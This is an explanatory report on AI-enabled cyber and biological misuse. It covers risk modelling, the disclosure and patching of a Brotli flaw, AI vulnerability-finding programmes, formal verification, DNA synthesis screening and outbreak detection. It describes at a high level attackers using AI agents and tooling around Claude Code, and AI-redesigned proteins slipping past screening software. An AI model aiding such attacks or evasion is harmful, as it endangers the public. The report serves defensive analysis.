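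The first two cost little compared with training a new model. A set of tools can take skill to build, but once someone publishes how to build it, others can copy it freely. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. They argue that developers will find it harder to anticipate everything other people can do with their models, which makes testing before release less reliable.

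In the worked example, the developer measured a success probability of 0.02 and a risk of 20. If better tools later raise the probability to 0.04, the risk doubles to 40, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. A defence that halves the damage brings the risk back to 20, even if the defenders don't know which tools the attackers used. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues recommend societal resilience measures, such as DNA order screening, to complement controls on models, companies and cloud providers. Those controls may fail or take a long time to mature.

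But better tools can also weaken the defence. A filter that stops half of all scam emails may stop far fewer once attackers use several models to write and test each message. Defences that don't have to recognise the attack should be less affected. A hospital can restore its files from an offline backup whether the intruder used a simple chatbot or several AI agents, provided the intruder couldn't reach the backup.

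One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any tools can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models might remain the most effective measure. Goemans and colleagues agree that such controls remain important, but answer that gains from outside the model let more people reach dangerous capabilities, even if the most advanced capabilities still require frontier models. Developers can also adapt, for instance by retesting released models when someone publishes a new technique, but this helps only with models that run on their own services.

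### The model's limits

Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and concede that some are false, although they think a developer can make each of them err on the side of caution. But evaluations that are too cautious would keep raising false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Most of the inputs are expert guesses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, before and after a discussion, how AI would change one type of cyberattack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew with the AI system's assumed abilities. When language models stood in for the experts, the estimated total risk was lower.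 Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

A real calculation would need values for *a* and *D*, and errors in them could make the calculated risks wrong by a large factor. The proportional effect of a defence is less sensitive to these errors. If the true damage per success were 1,000 instead of 100, the risk with safeguards would be 200 instead of 20, and halving *D* would still halve it. The difficult part is finding out whether a defence does halve the damage, which requires testing it.

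Under the formula, the number of attempts is also fixed, and the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. Murray and colleagues relax both assumptions in nine models of cyberattacks, where AI can change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk, and no single factor explained most of the increase across them. More recent news suggests that attempts are increasing. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that hackers are becoming "babysitters" for AI agents that attack websites autonomously.

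If AI doubled the attempts in the worked example from 10 to 20, the risk with safeguards would rise from 20 to 40. Halving the damage would only return it to 20, so a defence could work as planned while the harm stayed the same. Keeping *a* fixed also excludes deterrence. Police who arrest fraudsters may discourage others from trying, but the formula includes only their effect on the success or damage of the attempts that remain.

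Finally, the model treats attempts as independent, although many attacks share a method or a target. In late 2026 a single attacker stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations by targeting servers that ran the same software, Node.js. Harvard University and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank were among the victims (Cimpanu, 2026, *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*).

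Such links make very bad years more likely, even if they don't change the average risk. With ten independent attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds in about 18% of years, and all ten almost never do. If all ten depend on the same flaw, they might succeed or fail together, so that 98% of years have no damage and 2% have 1,000 units. The expected damage is still 20 units a year, but a hospital system or an insurer that could absorb one success might collapse under ten. A shared flaw can also help defenders, because a single repair can stop all ten attempts if every target installs it in time.

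## How can software and infrastructure be hardened before attackers use AI against them?

Before anyone can install a repair, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it and write the fix. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws, but the later steps still depend largely on human work by volunteers who check reports, companies that release updates, and hospitals or power utilities that have to find a safe time to install them. In 2026, a flaw in Brotli, a free Google library that compresses web pages so they load faster, went through the whole process, and several steps went badly.

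### One flaw from discovery to installation

*Brotli’s “harmless” bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) traces a flaw in Brotli's decoder, which unpacks compressed data, to a function that could not tell malformed data from data that was still arriving. An attacker could send data that made the decoder write outside the memory set aside for it. This could crash a server, reveal the contents of its memory or let the attacker run commands on it.

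OpenAI found the bug and fixed it in February. AI has greatly sped up this kind of discovery. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high-severity. That was almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

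The next step is to confirm that a bug is real and determine whether attackers could use it. AI can help by writing an attack that demonstrates the flaw. This step failed for Brotli, where nobody flagged the bug as a security issue, so the fix looked like routine maintenance.

Normally the finder then tells the software's maintainers privately. By convention, the details stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw. But *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Brotli's fix entered the library's public code on 27 February and stayed there for eight months with no release or warning. A skilled reader could have worked out the flaw from the fix, and AI makes this easier. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)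 summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, which makes secrecy less useful and fast releases more important.

The maintainers of Node.js, which runs many web servers and includes a copy of Brotli, disclosed the flaw on 21 October. They fixed three current versions but not the retired ones. Fixed versions of Brotli came out at about the same time. But Brotli's decoder is small and easy to copy, and developers had put it into databases, font software and many other programs. Each copy needs a separate fix, and OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) warns that updating Node.js or the operating system will leave many of them unfixed. AI can help search for forgotten copies, but the owners of those programs still have to release new versions.

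Downloading the update isn't enough to remove the flaw. According to *Broccoli2Shell* (2026), a website about the flaw, a running program keeps the old decoder until somebody restarts it, and a container, which packages a program with everything it needs, keeps it until somebody rebuilds the container.

Attackers were faster than many of these owners. By 26 October, five days after the disclosure, the security firm ELLIO had recorded attempts to exploit the flaw with publicly available attack code. A copy was at risk only if an attacker could send compressed data to it, but an organisation had to find its copies before it could tell which ones were at risk.

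### Programmes that find and repair flaws

The American research agency DARPA ran a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test how much of this work machines could do alone. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws that DARPA had planted in copies of real open-source programs (whose code anyone may read and reuse). The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted, and supplied 11 patches for them. Each task cost about $152 on average. The contest showed that automated repair could be cheap, but it ended with a working patch and so didn't test the later steps that delayed the Brotli fix.

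Google has gone further and put AI-written patches into software that people use. Its Big Sleep agent looks for flaws, while another agent, CodeMender, repairs them. When Google introduced CodeMender in October 2025, it said the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with human researchers reviewing each one. CodeMender can also rewrite code to remove a whole class of errors, which helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. In the image library libwebp, it added checks that stop a program from writing outside its allotted memory, the same type of error as in Brotli.

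Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, is much larger. In its first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, an internet company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148.

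Anthropic changed the programme's design in August 2026, when it began to let business customers scan their code with a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. It also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that the business customers receive the results but can't use the model directly. Sharing only the results lets Anthropic reach more defenders without giving each of them a tool that could also write attacks. But the results are sensitive too, because a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers.

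### From reported flaws to repaired ones

Partners such as Cisco and Microsoft may fix their own products without announcing it, so outsiders can't check most of Glasswing's results. The exception is open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the vulnerabilities it finds there, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the initial count.

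| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Repairs installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

The last row matters most for safety. Anthropic cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed. It publishes no estimate of how many users have each patch, so the programme's effect on exposure to attack is unknown.

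Anthropic has not reported most of the possible flaws to maintainers. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace, and it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. To avoid this delay, it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the independent review, in some cases at the maintainers' request, so some of these will be false alarms.

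The repair figures are in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them new since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, although maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

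Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger are therefore a reason to distrust the headline total of 37,966. VulnCheck cites them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but under this definition they are not evidence of that.

Only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic have been used in known attacks. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the programme's purpose. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws that defenders found late or not at all.

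VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings in May and was left with one low-severity flaw. In a later batch of 34 published reports, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Inflated severity ratings also make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

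Many of these maintainers are unpaid. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js and other JavaScript projects, closed its vulnerability-reporting office from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to let its volunteers rest. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the office still published 34 vulnerability records that month, more than in any previous month. No emergency arose during the break, but the Brotli disclosure came only 15 days after it ended. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

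Repair goes faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. In three weeks, business customers using Anthropic's scanning tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities, compared with 97 repairs in the open-source programme by about the same date. Careful checking also seems to help. In a small scanning effort of its own, KIberblick verified each of its 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have repaired 80% of them. This is weak evidence because it involves only 15 projects, but it suggests that a short list of reliable reports may lead to more repairs than a long list of doubtful ones.

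### How quickly do attackers and defenders move?

Attackers were already getting faster before the current AI models. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the average time from a patch to an attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. The Brotli attacks of October 2026 also began within five days of disclosure. One case isn't enough to tell how the average has changed, but it shows that owners of widely used software may have less than a week to respond.

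Defenders have two delays to measure. The first is the time it takes to write a patch. Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average counts only finished patches, which leaves out the slowest cases, so the true delay is probably longer.

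The second delay is the time it takes to install the patch. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, over the year. The median repair took 32 days. AI may lengthen this delay by helping to find more flaws, which leads to more patches. One 2026 release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and customers had to decide which to test and install first.

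A small calculation with invented numbers shows what happens if attackers speed up and defenders don't. Suppose 1,000 systems share a flaw, a patch comes out on day 0, and owners patch half of the remaining systems every *h* days. The first attack comes on day *t*. Exposure is the number of unpatched systems added up over every day from the first attack onwards:

exposure = 1,000 × (*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

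The last factor is the share of systems still unpatched when attacks begin, and *h* / ln 2 is the average number of days those systems stay unpatched after that.

| First attack | Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Exposure in system-days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 20 days | 10,200 |
| Day 2 | 20 days | 26,900 |
| Day 2 | 8 days | 9,700 |

If the first attack comes on day 2 instead of day 30, exposure rises about 2.6 times, even if defenders patch as fast as before. To restore the old level, they would have to patch half of the remaining systems about every 8 days instead of every 20. They would have to keep up this faster pace for every serious flaw while the number of flaws is also rising.

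The formula measures exposure rather than damage. It treats every system as equally valuable and every day as equally dangerous, but attackers may target the most valuable systems first. Defenders can limit the damage by patching those systems before the others.

The calculation also assumes that the flaw is secret until the patch comes out. Brotli's fix was public for 236 days before it was released. If an attacker had noticed it on the first day, 1,000 systems would have accumulated 236,000 system-days of exposure before their owners could install the patch, almost nine times the exposure in the table's worst case. For a flaw like this, releasing the fix promptly would help far more than installing it faster.

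### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some systems never receive a patch. Servers running a retired version of Node.js have to move to a newer one, which may break programs that depend on the old version. Industrial controllers in factories and power stations can stay in service for decades, sometimes outlasting the companies that made them. Other systems have a patch that their owners can't install right away. A water utility can't restart its pumps whenever an update arrives, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner.

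These systems soon account for most of the total exposure. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 systems in the example can never be patched, and that owners of the other 900 patch half of those still unpatched every 8 days. If attacks start on day 2, the 900 accumulate about 8,700 system-days of exposure by day 100. The 100 unpatchable systems accumulate 9,800, which faster patching would not reduce.

Owners can still make such equipment harder to reach. They can disconnect it from the internet, allow only a few computers to communicate with it, require a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in, and keep detailed logs to notice intruders. Anthropic recommends similar basic measures from American and British government guidance because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. They also help against flaws that only the attacker knows about. But they take staff time, and one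 forgotten connection can undo the isolation, so owners need to check the isolation regularly. Where a long interruption would endanger people, owners need a plan for working without the system.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) makes faster patching, including in critical infrastructure, a research priority. Replacing the oldest equipment may be a more useful investment than patching it faster.

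### Proving that a flaw is absent

All the programmes so far look for flaws one at a time, and a search that finds nothing may have missed something. Formal verification can rule flaws out. Someone writes an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, then constructs a mathematical proof that the program complies, and separate software checks every step. This used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

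Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. For each library, OSS-Fuzz has one or more small test programs that pass an input to the library's code. Fuzzing can try millions of inputs this way, but it can't try every possible input.

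Claude turned these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that for every input up to a fixed size, the compiled program finishes normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its internal checks. Where a bug made a theorem false, Claude had to fix the code before it could prove the theorem. It found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), too many for a person to read, so software checks them.

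Trying to prove this would have exposed the Brotli flaw if the test program reached the faulty function. Nobody would have had to recognise the bug as a security problem, because a write outside the allotted memory makes the theorem false whether or not an attacker can exploit it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. They don't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, and they assume that the real chip and operating system behave like the model.

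Most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering the whole run of an ordinary x86 program under Linux. That proof covers only one program, so the large-scale proofs do not yet extend to the machines that most attackers target.

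A program can also be insecure without crashing. One of the most serious flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. It let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, so that a fake bank page would look genuine. The library can accept a forged certificate without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would not reveal the flaw. To rule it out, someone would have to state precisely which certificates the library should accept and prove that it accepts no others.

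Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right statement to prove and the right model of the program's surroundings. Both work for a company that sells verification services, but the wolfSSL example supports their point. A proof also applies only to the verified version of the code, which users still have to install.

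### Does AI favour defenders in the long run?

Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually make software much safer, because developers will catch flaws before release. It warns that a dangerous period will come first, in which AI finds flaws faster than people repair them.

There are good reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Developers can scan their code before release, while attackers usually have to wait until after it. Developers can also fix the code, and a single fix closes off that flaw to every attacker. Formal proofs could permanently eliminate some types of flaw.

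Mozilla used a strong AI model to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox, and two Firefox versions later a stronger model helped it find 271 more. So when a scan finds nothing, there may still be flaws that the model can't detect. Defenders would have to repeat the search with each new model, ideally before attackers get a similar one. New code also brings new flaws, so the long-run claim depends on developers removing flaws faster than they add them. Nobody has yet shown that they do for software as a whole.

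Some users will also benefit much sooner than others. A browser maker with its own security team and automatic updates can find a flaw, fix it and protect most of its users within days. A volunteer project may take months to fix a similar flaw, and a hospital with an unsupported scanner may never receive a fix. Even if the average program becomes safer, attackers can concentrate on the systems that remain vulnerable.

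The danger of the transition depends on the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. At the current pace of open-weight models, that is about a year at most. Between late May and early November, open-source maintainers repaired about 100 of the flaws Anthropic reported each month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 that remained. The true backlog is smaller, since some reports are false alarms or describe minor bugs, and maintainers can repair the worst flaws first. But to clear it within even a 12-month buffer, they would need it to be about a quarter of 4,458, and Anthropic is still adding reports.

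Early access for defenders is still worthwhile under these conditions, but its value now depends more on paying people to check reports, release fixes and install them than on finding more flaws. A programme that reported only its most serious, fully verified findings and helped maintainers fix them might reduce exposure more than one that found ten times as many flaws.

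## How can society make biological attacks harder to carry out and easier to contain?

Defenders against a biological attack have to make dangerous material hard to obtain, notice an outbreak early, and slow its spread while researchers develop vaccines and treatments. They can't update human bodies the way Mozilla could repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox and send the repairs to its users.

### How DNA suppliers check orders

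Many laboratories buy custom DNA instead of making it. A researcher sends a supplier a DNA sequence, written in four letters that stand for its building blocks (nucleotides), and the supplier makes the strand chemically and ships it. Suppliers also sell RNA, which, like DNA, is a nucleic acid. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes synthetic nucleic acids as essential for work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops. It treats the order as a critical point of control because that is where a digital design becomes physical material.

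The concern is older than current AI. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins to find "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA known to be linked to a pathogen or toxin. Staff confirm the customer's identity and check that they have a legitimate use for the material. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer.

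A match is rarely a sign of crime, since vaccine researchers often need pieces of dangerous viruses. The supplier therefore reviews a flagged order, asks the customer about the work, and ships the DNA only if the answers are satisfactory. RAND assumes in its model that these checks cost €100 per flagged order, which it considers a cautious estimate. A refusal protects people better if the supplier also reports it, because other suppliers won't otherwise know about the order.

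### Who has to screen?

| | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply | What is pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Two bills that would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers |
| European Union | No legal duty to screen | Nobody | The Biotech Act, which would make screening mandatory |
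| United Kingdom | Official guidance | Nobody | Ministers are considering legislation |

The new American policy on DNA screening replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the rules. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers and keep records for at least eight years. The organisation that runs the software reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve.

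According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. Buyers who ignore the list can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Universities have a reason to supervise purchases because one researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Suppliers can't screen DNA that customers make themselves, so the machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. But this requirement applies only to newly sold machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's concern about the many machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to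 buy back or exchange these machines, but doesn't require it.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are outside the policy too. Suppliers that serve both federal and private customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, so even perfect screening would leave other routes open. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for all the work it has to do in a short time.

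Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close some of these gaps. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) listed the House bill, dated 31 August 2026, as still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. This makes commercial sense because a firm that screens pays the full cost itself and may deliver more slowly, while everyone benefits, including customers of competitors that don't screen. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

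The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 includes measures against the misuse of biotechnology. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's summary, lists screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines. The package was still under negotiation in June 2026, when Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported that ministers had agreed their position on a companion directive.

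The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is not legally binding. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering changing existing law to require firms to verify that their customers are legitimate and to inform the authorities.

RAND estimated what Europe would gain from three screening policies over ten years. Voluntary guidance would produce net benefits of €193 million a year. Making screening a condition of EU research funding, as the American policy does for federal funding, would produce about €1.1 billion, and a law covering every supplier about €4.6 billion. In this model, the funding rule produces only about a quarter of the benefit of the general law. An attacker who doesn't depend on public grants can avoid the funding rule, but would find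 few suppliers that don't screen under a general law.

These benefits are modelled and depend on guesses about how often someone would attempt an attack and how much harm it would do. RAND's funding included a gift from Sentinel Bio, an organisation that promotes DNA screening. A British analysis found a smaller return of about £3.50 for every £1 spent, compared with €6 for every €1 in RAND's mandatory option. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites the British figure and notes that free screening software has considerably reduced suppliers' costs. Because the costs are modest and fairly well known, a general law can be justified even if its benefits are smaller than either study estimates.

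No country can require screening everywhere, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread the practice, because foreign suppliers would have to meet American rules to sell there. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, such as unannounced test orders. They also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

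A rough calculation shows why that uncertainty matters. If 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those recognise a dangerous sequence, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of reaching one that would detect the order. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid that risk by ordering from one of them.

### A gap in the screening software

Comparing orders with a database works well when the dangerous sequence resembles a known one. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as AI produces sequences less like those found in nature.

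Researchers at Microsoft and several partner organisations used openly available AI software to redesign 72 proteins of concern (Wittmann et al., 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*). They generated more than 70,000 variants on a computer and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. Results varied widely, and the weakest tool flagged only about 23% of the variants.

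The researchers then treated the gap like a software security flaw, telling the tools' developers and government officials in confidence and working with the developers on repairs before publishing. The updated tools flagged an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep the original protein's function. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 23%, which covers all the variants but only one tool.

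The team made none of these proteins in a laboratory. It used computer predictions to decide which variants were worrying, so some of those might be harmless, and some that the software rated as unlikely to work might be dangerous. The study is good evidence that screening software can be repaired once someone finds a gap, but the 97% figure applies only to the proteins and design software it covered. As with Firefox, testers would have to repeat the search for gaps whenever design software improves, which is why NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

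Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio watermarks AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give suppliers more confidence in the orders they ship. SynthID Bio is only a proof of concept, and attackers can avoid it as easily as other watermarks. It might still save time by helping suppliers trace an unfamiliar sequence to a known design tool.

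### Detecting an outbreak before doctors do

If an attacker gets past every check, detecting the outbreak early can still limit the harm. Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have unusual symptoms and the standard tests come back negative. By then the disease may have been spreading for weeks, or much longer if it has few early symptoms.

Metagenomic sequencing is another way to detect pathogens. A laboratory takes a sample of wastewater, or pools nasal swabs from many travellers, and reads a random selection of the genetic fragments in it. An ordinary test finds only the pathogen it was designed for, but this method can pick up any organism with DNA or RNA, including one nobody has seen before. It is hard to tell which of the millions of unfamiliar fragments matter, because most come from gut bacteria, food and viruses that infect plants or bacteria.

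The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped to found, uses growth as one of its clues. Early in an epidemic, each infected person infects more than one other on average, so cases double at a fairly steady interval. If *N*₀ people have the disease at the start and the number doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days the number is

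N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

A contagious pathogen's fragments increase in the same way. Fragments from food or gut bacteria rise and fall with diet and season, but few keep doubling for weeks in many places at once. Any fragment that follows this pattern deserves investigation, even if it matches nothing in a database. Ordinary flu and new variants of familiar viruses also grow exponentially, so analysts have to separate them from anything more alarming. The method gives no warning of an agent like anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person.

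The sensitivity of sewage monitoring depends heavily on how many genetic fragments the laboratory reads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people share a sewer system and new infections double every week. When 1% of them catch the virus in a week, one in every 10 million fragments comes from the virus. The laboratory raises an alarm once it finds 10 such fragments in a week.

| Fragments read per week | New infections in the week of the alarm | People infected so far |
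|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 200 |

The last column is twice the middle one because the earlier weeks add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the middle column's figure. Each tenfold increase in sequencing cuts the number of infections before the alarm by 90%, but the alarm comes only 3.3 weeks earlier, the time in which cases grow tenfold (10 days for a disease that doubles every three days). If the laboratory takes two weeks to process a sample, four times as many people will have caught the virus by the time anyone hears of it.

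The sensitivity of wastewater monitoring varies widely between viruses. Some viruses pass into wastewater in large amounts, while others stay mostly in the nose and throat, where swabs detect them better. Swab samples are also less diluted than sewage, but collecting them requires persuading people to provide them.

Published estimates suggest that disease monitoring would not catch an outbreak early enough to stop it at a handful of cases. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (Liu et al., 2023) simulated how monitoring would have performed in Wuhan. The paper estimated that about 3,400 people had caught the virus by the time doctors discovered it. Routine testing of hospital patients for unknown pathogens would have found it at about 2,300 infections, less than half a week earlier. Wastewater monitoring would not have been any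 faster, because Wuhan's sewers serve so many people that a few thousand infections are hard to detect. In the model, wastewater monitoring did help with smaller sewer systems and with diseases that spread for a long time without symptoms, such as polio or HIV.

That last result matters for deliberate attacks because doctors are most likely to miss an agent that spreads quietly. London provided a real example in 2022, when routine sewage tests found poliovirus over several months before any case of paralysis. Health authorities offered an extra vaccine dose to children aged one to nine. However, the laboratory was looking for polio and a vaccine already existed, so this doesn't show how quickly anyone would recognise and contain a new agent.

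Testing travellers has a similar record. An American programme that tested volunteers at airports found the BA.2 variant of the coronavirus a week before anyone else in the country reported it, and the BA.3 variant 43 days before. These, too, were versions of a virus that the programme was testing for. Liu and colleagues found that monitoring air travel wouldn't speed up the discovery of a new outbreak in most of their scenarios. Its main use may be to detect when a disease has arrived from another country.

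An early alarm also has to lead to action. A common international target, known as 7-1-7, allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to report it and seven to start an effective response. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some classes of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats attribution, or finding out who was behind an attack, as a form of deterrence, though terrorist groups may fear it less than states do.

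### Slowing the spread

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and several imperfect measures can achieve this together. Suppose each case of a new disease leads to 2.5 others. If masks prevent 30% of infections, cleaner air prevents 30% of those that remain, and fewer meetings prevent 20% of the rest, each case leads to 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.98 others, and the epidemic slowly declines. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the measures work independently.

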